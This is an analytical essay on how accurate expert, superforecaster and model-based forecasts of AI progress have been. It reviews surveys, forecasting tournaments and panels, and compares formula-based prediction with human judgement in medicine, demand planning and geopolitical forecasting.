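Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, mostly widened his model's forecast. The model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80% because they seemed too confident. If AC arrives before 2030, he will score slightly worse than his model on the 2030 question, with a Brier loss of 0.16 instead of 0.09. Kokotajlo will score about as well as his model because he kept almost exactly to its dates for AC.

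## How accurate have experts and skilled forecasters been about AI?

The AI Futures Project's record covers a few people who have spent years on AI timelines. Thousands of AI researchers, economists and superforecasters have also made forecasts, in settings ranging from public remarks to paid tournaments. Most groups underestimated progress on the short-range benchmark questions that have since been resolved. These results are much weaker evidence of how well calibrated anyone was, and almost no evidence of how accurate their AGI dates are.

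Public remarks by AI company leaders are the least structured forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. That period has not ended. If a leader named a year without giving a probability, even a miss will not show whether the leader was overconfident.

### Surveys of AI researchers

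AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The surveys' main question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question is about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption.

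*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the dates for the first three surveys, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported its results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of full automation (every occupation) |
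|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and by another five in the latest survey. (Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for 2022.) ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 13-year shift shows that researchers changed their minds, but not whether either date was accurate.

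AI Impacts calculates these dates by asking each person for three points, fitting a smooth probability curve through them, and averaging the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which isn't quite the median researcher's view, though people often quote it that way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median answer for full automation was a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. That puts the 50% date at 2116, twenty years earlier than the averaged curve does.

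AI Impacts published its latest survey answers 21 months after collecting them. It had emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample because those companies now publish less research. This may matter less than it seems, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists.

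Researchers in the 2023 survey also forecast when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks. They gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028. These forecasts could show how accurate the researchers are long before HLMI arrives, but AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. If no laboratory tries, nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

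Researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, even though the HLMI date had moved earlier. Moving a date later is reasonable when a milestone isn't reached as expected. But AI Impacts kept every task on the list whether or not its staff thought AI could already do it, so some respondents may have given future dates for tasks AI could already do.

### How the wording changes the date

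AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of two question formats. In the first, it fixes the probabilities and asks in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. In the second, it fixes the years and asks how likely HLMI is to arrive within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats elicit three points on the same probability curve, so a coherent person would give consistent answers to both.

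| Question in the 2023 survey | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, with fixed probabilities | 17 |
| HLMI, with fixed years | 34 |
| HLMI, both formats combined | 24 |
| Human-level performance in the respondent's own area, extrapolated from past progress | 19 |
| Full automation of labor | 93 |

Changing the question format doubles the forecast time to HLMI. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years within one definition, but here the shift is 17 years, more than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change between surveys was still real, because even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined 2022 date.

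The difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is larger and harder to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or close to it. Full automation should therefore be at least about as likely as HLMI by any given year. But the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, and their 50% date for full automation was 69 years later than their 50% date for HLMI, so at most one of those 50% dates can be a good estimate.

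Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates for HLMI and full automation differ. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a particularly difficult job first could well make the final date later. Other forecasts from 2023 were much closer to the HLMI date than to the full-automation date, including 2039 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, although their definitions differed.

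One response is to publish a range instead of a single year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This conveys the uncertainty better, but a range that wide will not be much use for judging the experts' accuracy before the second half of the century.

### Medians for 2025

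Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores can be checked quickly, and some have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench and fairly close for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems.

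Forecasters expected a score of 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. Epoch AI called this fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

These errors are weak evidence about calibration, because a calibrated forecaster's medians are too low about half the time. A score of 82% on Cybench might have fallen well within some forecasters' ranges and far outside others'.

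### Steinhardt's forecasts on MATH

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts from people on the platform Hypermind. They gave probability distributions for scores on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. At the time, the best AI scored 6.9% on MATH, and its creators thought that larger models alone would not be enough to solve the benchmark.

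The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress. But one of the forecasters noted in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* that the score for mid-2022 was 50.3%, so nearly all the progress they had expected over four years happened in one year.

In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on the MATH benchmark as much faster than predicted. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he recalls that the true scores fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. He says that he and the AI experts he had spoken to also underestimated progress, though his evidence for this is anecdotal because they had not registered forecasts.

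The forecasters missed on calibration as well as on the median, because they had given such high scores a low probability. But the platform may have made some of them look more confident than they were, because its interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. The forecaster who wrote the comment had complained about this limit in his notes on MMLU, and thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. But he was 90% sure that, even with a wider distribution, the MATH result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

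The sample was also small. It covered four benchmarks in one year, and the results were not independent because the same few language models set the records. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence of the opposite error: forecasters expected more progress than occurred. MATH and MMLU are probably more relevant to general ability than the average Metaculus question, but they are only two benchmarks.

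Steinhardt responded to the miss by registering his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022, a year before they resolved, which let him later score them alongside those from Hypermind and Metaculus. He also compared all of these forecasts with those from a much larger tournament that ran from June to October 2022. For most of that time, the tournament's participants could have looked up how badly the first forecasts had missed, but they still underestimated progress.

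### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. They answered up to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade people with opposing views. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts had given to four AI outcomes.

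| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached. They are better evidence of calibration than a median would be. The superforecasters gave the QuALITY result a 20.1% chance, so that miss was unremarkable, but they gave the olympiad result only 2.3%, and events with that probability should happen about once in 43 forecasts. Four misses in the same direction suggest more than bad luck, although these outcomes were no more independent than those in Steinhardt's forecasts.

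Domain experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did, so they scored better on these questions, but this does not necessarily mean they understood AI better. In climate technology, where progress was slower than forecasters expected, domain experts were less accurate than superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The climate and AI experts were presumably mostly different people, but both groups expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate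 on climate.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen, such as the use of weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. Simple rules easily do well on such questions, so the result does not show that they would have beaten people on AI, where a forecast of no change would have missed all the progress on the benchmarks.

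The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. A median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. It can't correct an error that most of the group shares, and most participants underestimated AI.

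The institute had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose views on long-range risk to trust. The participants disagreed widely about those risks. According to Grace and colleagues, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. But the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. All the correlations between accuracy and long-range risk estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

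The two skills could still be related. With only 38 resolved questions, luck affects each person's accuracy score, and that noise weakens any correlation. The outcomes of the long-range questions are also unknown, so the comparison is between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their opinions on the long-range ones. Finding that accurate forecasters lean one way would have been useful, but they could still all have been wrong about 2100.

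The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has not, their Brier losses will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a negligible difference. If he has, their Brier losses will be 0.98 and 0.83, and their log losses 4.6 and 2.4. So the groups' scores on this question will differ much only if AGI arrives early, and even then the difference will rest on a single outcome.

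### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT collected nearly all its forecasts in a few months of 2022, so it can't show how the same people respond to later news. FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow opinions over time. It surveys 339 experts monthly, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words in total explaining their forecasts.

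For most quantities, panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so LEAP can test their calibration once enough questions resolve. The published medians omit most of this information. Across the questions with recorded uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts.

Even carefully designed surveys can have problems with wording. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030 and gave the current share as 2%. A newer version of the source gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% was nine times the figure experts saw, but only a little over four times the newer one. If the true share in 2030 is well above 18%, the low starting figure may partly explain why the forecast was too low.

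Experts underestimated early progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030.

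The benchmark's problems change over time, however. GPT-5.2 achieved its score on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and FRI notes that scores on later sets may be lower. This makes the score weaker evidence of lasting progress. Lower scores would not make the forecast more accurate, though, because the question will resolve at 33% or higher regardless.

A reader commented below the announcement that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the survey went out, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The best single score therefore rose from one to five, while the number of problems solved by any model rose from three to five. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. An AI that could solve 14% of such problems on average would have about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. Luck is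 an unlikely explanation for one model's score on one set, but it becomes more likely when many models try several sets and only the best score counts.

The result shows that the median forecast was too low on one question, but not how many experts' own ranges for 2026 included 33%. Some panelists expected much faster progress than the median forecast. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

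### The 2026 forecasts of time horizon and AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' median implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, the rate METR found in 2025. If it instead doubled every four months, as a more recent estimate suggests, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of December.

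The same panelists estimated when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The medians were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If the horizon grew from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 2026 and continued at the same rate, it would pass eight hours in about September 2027. For it to reach eight hours only in 2030, each doubling after 2026 would have to take at least 29 months. Either the median expert expected progress to slow abruptly, or many experts answered the two questions without comparing them.

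METR published its results for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so many panelists probably answered without them. A horizon measured on METR's new tasks from November 2026 also may not be comparable with the 1.5 hours that panelists saw in April.

The AGI question in the same survey concerned an AI system on sale that can beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The experts' median date was 2050 (FRI, 2026). This milestone is in most respects easier than HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet the date is eight years later than the one AI Impacts got for HLMI in December 2024.

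Different samples may explain part of the difference, but the wording probably matters too. LEAP's question is about when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI arrives. Respondents first gave the probability of such agreement before 2100, then the year they expected it if it happened. Someone who gives agreement a 70% chance, and names 2050 as the median year if it happens, gives only a 35% chance of agreement by 2050. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not would therefore overstate what they said.

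Panelists' average ratings of AI's future impact also rose between surveys. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how large that impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The superforecasters' average rose more, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. It is too early to know whether these changes made either group more accurate, since the question is about 2040.

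### Forecasts of what the panel will think

Respondents to the first LEAP survey read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of that year. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues presented in 2025 as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability.

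Suppose one panelist is sure that the panel will be divided in 2030, with 23% choosing "rapid" and most of the others "moderate". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first sees almost no chance that a majority will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. The second panelist might not know whether to answer 23%, the average share, or zero, the most likely share.

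A researcher at the institute defended the format, saying it lets LEAP reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. The institute nevertheless changed the wording. A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* quotes the new version, which says the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The comment also credits titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*'s models, with a detailed explanation of the error.

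Critics also disputed the scenario descriptions. In the slow scenario, AI could already do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots could load a dishwasher. Murphy and colleagues summarised this as few improvements on current abilities, but the critics thought it assumed a lot of progress. Anyone who expected AI to stall completely still had to choose "slow" as the nearest match, so the average of 28% for that scenario combines very different expectations.

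In 2030 the institute can compare the predicted shares with the panel's actual votes. This will test how well panelists predicted one another's opinions, but not their calibration on AI progress, because they did not say how likely they thought any of the three scenarios was.

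## In other fields, do models, judgement or judgement-adjusted models forecast better?

We can't yet tell whether models or people forecast AI progress better, because too few of their forecasts have resolved. Clinics, retailers and intelligence agencies make predictions that often resolve within weeks or months, and researchers have scored many thousands of them. In these fields, models usually do at least as well as unaided experts. Experts who adjust a model's forecast sometimes improve it, but many of their adjustments make it less accurate.

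### Formulas against clinicians

In clinical prediction, a professional studies the facts of a case and judges what will happen, for example whether a patient will attempt suicide. In mechanical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared the two methods.

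The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than the clinicians' predictions. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians' were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, neither had much of an advantage. A clinic that switched to a formula would therefore rarely have lost much accuracy, but it might not have gained much.

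The advantage was consistent across types of judge, levels of experience and kinds of data. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview with the patient, perhaps because interviews supply vivid details that predict little. The results don't show that expertise is useless, because the studies tested how to combine information, not how to collect it, and a formula can use clinicians' ratings.

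### Adjusting a formula's forecast

In many companies, a computer program extrapolates past sales of each product, then planners adjust the forecast if they know of something that past sales don't reflect, such as a coming promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 of these forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

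An earlier version of the analysis, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), shows how much the results differed between companies. Three manufacturers made monthly forecasts and adjusted between 61% and 92% of them. A retailer made weekly forecasts for two groups of products and adjusted 14% in one group and 8% in the other. The table gives the median error as a percentage of actual sales. Its second column shows the error from using the last period's sales as the forecast.

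| Adjustment | Repeat last sales | Program's forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 25.8% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 25.2% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 20.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 14.7% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The retailer's upward adjustments doubled the typical error, and about half of them were in the wrong direction. The program's forecasts for those products had been neither too high nor too low on average, so there was no general shortfall to correct. For the manufacturers, upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the mean error from 29.1% to 39.6%, even after the researchers removed the most extreme 2% of cases. Most of the rise in the mean must therefore have come from a minority of adjustments that were badly wrong.

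Planners chose the right direction more often when they made large adjustments. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. Fildes and colleagues take a large adjustment as a sign that the planners had reliable information. Small adjustments may often be a response to noise. The researchers cite an experiment in which people kept making unnecessary adjustments even when a display showed that these were costing them money.

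Large upward adjustments, by contrast, often went too far. An adjustment in the right direction that stops short of the true figure always reduces the error, so a company could improve its forecasts by shrinking its planners' most optimistic adjustments. The 2009 study developed statistical models to remove such biases, which adds a third step to the forecast after the original model and the planners' adjustments.

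Regular feedback did not stop a manufacturer's planners from making mistakes. After they adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction, 33% of their adjustments in the next period were also in the wrong direction, almost the same as the overall rate of 32%.

A newer analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, makes the case for adjustment look weaker. It applied one method to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically reduced bias and error for only just over half of the products. The results also varied between datasets, so a company can't assume that its planners help just because planners elsewhere did.

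### How far people move on new evidence

Bayes' rule also adjusts a forecast for new information, and psychologists have tested how closely people follow it. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards ran experiments in which the correct answer was known exactly. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, describes one of them in an online encyclopedia. One bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

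Before the draws, the odds are 1 to 1. Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as likely. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving a likelihood ratio of

(7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6.

The posterior odds are therefore 29.6 to 1, a probability of about 97%. Most people said about 70%, which would be correct after a single red chip. In log odds, they moved only a quarter as far as Bayes' rule requires.

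Edwards called this conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), he writes that people's opinions change in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' theorem gives, but by too little. In three experiments, reported in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that the bias did not depend on the prior or shrink as people saw more data, but did shrink when each observation was weaker evidence. This is consistent with the later finding by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler that people underreact to strong signals and overreact to weak ones.

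Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the exact likelihoods, so Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how accurate forecasters behave. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which won a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The main sample was 515 people who worked alone and forecast 481 questions in total, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. The researchers measured each person's updating habits on a random half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half, so luck on a few questions could not produce a link between the two.

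The average forecaster made one initial forecast per question and updated it once, changing it by 20 percentage points. The tournament used a version of the Brier loss that runs from 0 to 2, twice the range used so far. An untrained forecaster with average habits had a predicted loss of 0.36. The predicted loss was 0.33 for those who changed their forecasts by 10 points instead of 20, and also for those who made 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7. People who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse than average.

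Atanasov and colleagues also divided the forecasters into four groups and split each group's Brier loss into parts. Calibration error is lower for better-calibrated forecasters. Discrimination is higher for those who give clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. A group's total loss is its calibration error minus its discrimination, plus 0.583, which reflects how uncertain the questions were.

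| Updates | Brier loss | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

People who made small, frequent updates were the best calibrated, but calibration explains only 15% of the gap between the best and worst groups. The other 85% comes from discrimination, the ability to tell which events would happen.

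The size and frequency of updates mattered for different reasons. People who made small updates had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who updated often started no better than others but became more accurate while a question was open. They also benefited from the scoring method, which used each person's most recent forecast every day, so outdated forecasts kept losing points.

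Forecasters would not have done better by shrinking their updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update shrunk by up to 30%, the final ones became up to 4% worse. Enlarging the updates by 20% to 30% improved them by 0.3%. By this measure, forecasters underreacted slightly. But on Augenblick and Rabin's test, their beliefs moved too much on average, and only those who made small updates moved by about the right amount. Both can be true because someone can swing back and forth too much and still end up too close to 50%.

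In the tournament, forecasters who made small updates tended to be more accurate, but in the four companies, small adjustments often made forecasts worse. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people know how far to trust their own earlier reasoning but not how far to trust a program's. They also suspect that some planners made small changes to look attentive. The company study also compared large and small adjustments, whereas the tournament study compared people who usually make large updates with people who usually make small ones.

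### Training, teams and performance weights

In the first two years of the same tournament, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues tested three ways to improve forecasting, which they report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). They trained some forecasters in probability, including how to use reference classes and average several estimates. They put some in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. They also tracked everyone's accuracy and placed the top 2% in elite teams. All three interventions improved both calibration and discrimination.

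The evidence for training is strong because the project randomly assigned people to it. The training took about an hour and improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% in each of the four seasons. Trained forecasters also made 12% smaller updates, which accounted for an estimated 29% of the benefit.

The effect of tracking is harder to judge. The best 2% in any year include some people who were lucky, so their advantage should shrink the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that it did not shrink for two years in a row. But these people also joined elite teams, and working with other good forecasters may have made up for the luck they lost. Their later results therefore don't show how much of the advantage came from selecting good forecasters and how much came from putting them together.

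Other evidence shows that skill persists. *Small steps to accuracy* found a correlation of 0.75 between people's accuracy on one half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and 199 events from the tournament, found that accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time, and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness helped predict it. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) again found that intelligence predicted accuracy, in two seasons of another geopolitical tournament.

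If skill persists, it makes sense to give people with better records more weight. Roger Cooke's Classical Model does this without waiting years for a record to build up. Experts first answer calibration questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each unknown quantity, they typically give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The method scores how well the true answers fit those percentiles and how narrow each expert's distributions are. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores.

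With 20 calibration questions, a calibrated expert should have, on average, one true value below their 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th. If expert A's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, the standard test gives a score of about 0.62, meaning that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 62% of the time. If expert B's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, the score is about 0.00014. B therefore gets almost no weight, because B's distributions would have to be about 4,500 times as informative as A's for the two to be weighted equally.

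Such overconfidence is common. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* covers 33 applications of the method from 2006 to March 2015, in which fewer than a third of the individual experts passed the calibration test. Their 2017 paper, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But this comparison used the same calibration questions to set and test the weights, which favours performance weights.

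A fair test needs new outcomes, but the quantities in these studies rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting scored about three quarters as high as equal weighting on calibration, but its forecasts were about twice as informative. On the product of the two scores, performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Someone who cares mainly about calibration could reasonably read these results as a case for equal weights.

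*Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* is more favourable to performance weights. In this study of whether two invasive fish could establish themselves in Lake Erie, the weights did somewhat worse on new questions than on the ones used to set them, but still beat equal weights.

These tests have two weaknesses. Holding back 20% of ten calibration questions leaves only two for each test, so individual results are noisy. More importantly, the tests show whether skill carries over from one calibration question to another, not whether it carries over to the harder questions the experts were consulted about.

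### What may not carry over to AI

A clinic can fit a formula to thousands of patients whose outcomes it knows, but AGI has no past arrivals to fit a model to, so Cotra, the AI Futures Project and others chose many of their models' inputs by judgement. The 10% advantage that Grove and colleagues found for formulas is therefore little evidence that these models forecast AGI better than their creators' unaided judgement. Trends fitted to benchmark scores are closer to the formulas Grove and colleagues studied, because they use many past measurements, but they depend on progress continuing in the same way.

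Part of a formula's advantage may come from consistency, which doesn't require outcome data. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave two forecasts about AI's time horizon that were hard to reconcile. A model that derived both forecasts from one growth curve would have made them consistent, though both could still have been wrong.

The company data support adjustments based on specific information that the formula leaves out more than adjustments based on general distrust of the formula. Eli Lifland has made both kinds. He moved his AGI date earlier than his model's because the model ignored AI's help with hardware design, much as a planner might adjust a sales forecast for a promotion that the software leaves out. He also added time because an earlier model might be flawed in some unknown way, which is more like a planner distrusting the software. The data don't show how large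 either kind of adjustment should be. Nor do they show whether AI forecasters should move their dates earlier or later, since upward adjustments did harm because planners were too optimistic about sales.

Atanasov and colleagues warn that the link between small updates and accuracy may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, which release important results all at once. METR's report on Anthropic similarly revealed months of private evidence in one day. A large revision after such a report is not in itself a sign of poor forecasting. The urn experiments can't show that a small revision would have been too conservative either, because nobody knows how much more likely the report was under fast progress than under slow progress.

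Training forecasters and weighting them by performance depend most on feedback. Tournament forecasters could see their scores and rankings throughout each season, and most questions resolved within a few months. AI forecasters can practise on benchmark questions, and an analyst could use the same questions to set Cooke's weights. But this would give more weight to forecasters who are good at predicting benchmark scores, and that skill may not extend to predicting AGI dates.

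## Which approach has been best calibrated on AI progress?

No study has tested a revised explicit model, strict Bayesian updating and unstructured expert judgement on the same AI questions, so nobody can yet say which is best calibrated. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. The evidence comes from separate exercises with different questions, dates and people, and most of them score only a central estimate, which reveals little about calibration.

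### Todd's scores for 18 months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, made the widest recent comparison, covering superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself over about 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

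Many of his questions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Typical forecast by others | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours (about 5 to 9) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
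| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Interval included the outcome | 5.7% |
| AI company revenue, annualised, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench figure is higher than the 33% the institute reported for a model from the same period, possibly because the two used different sets of problems. Todd's forecast was too low by either figure.

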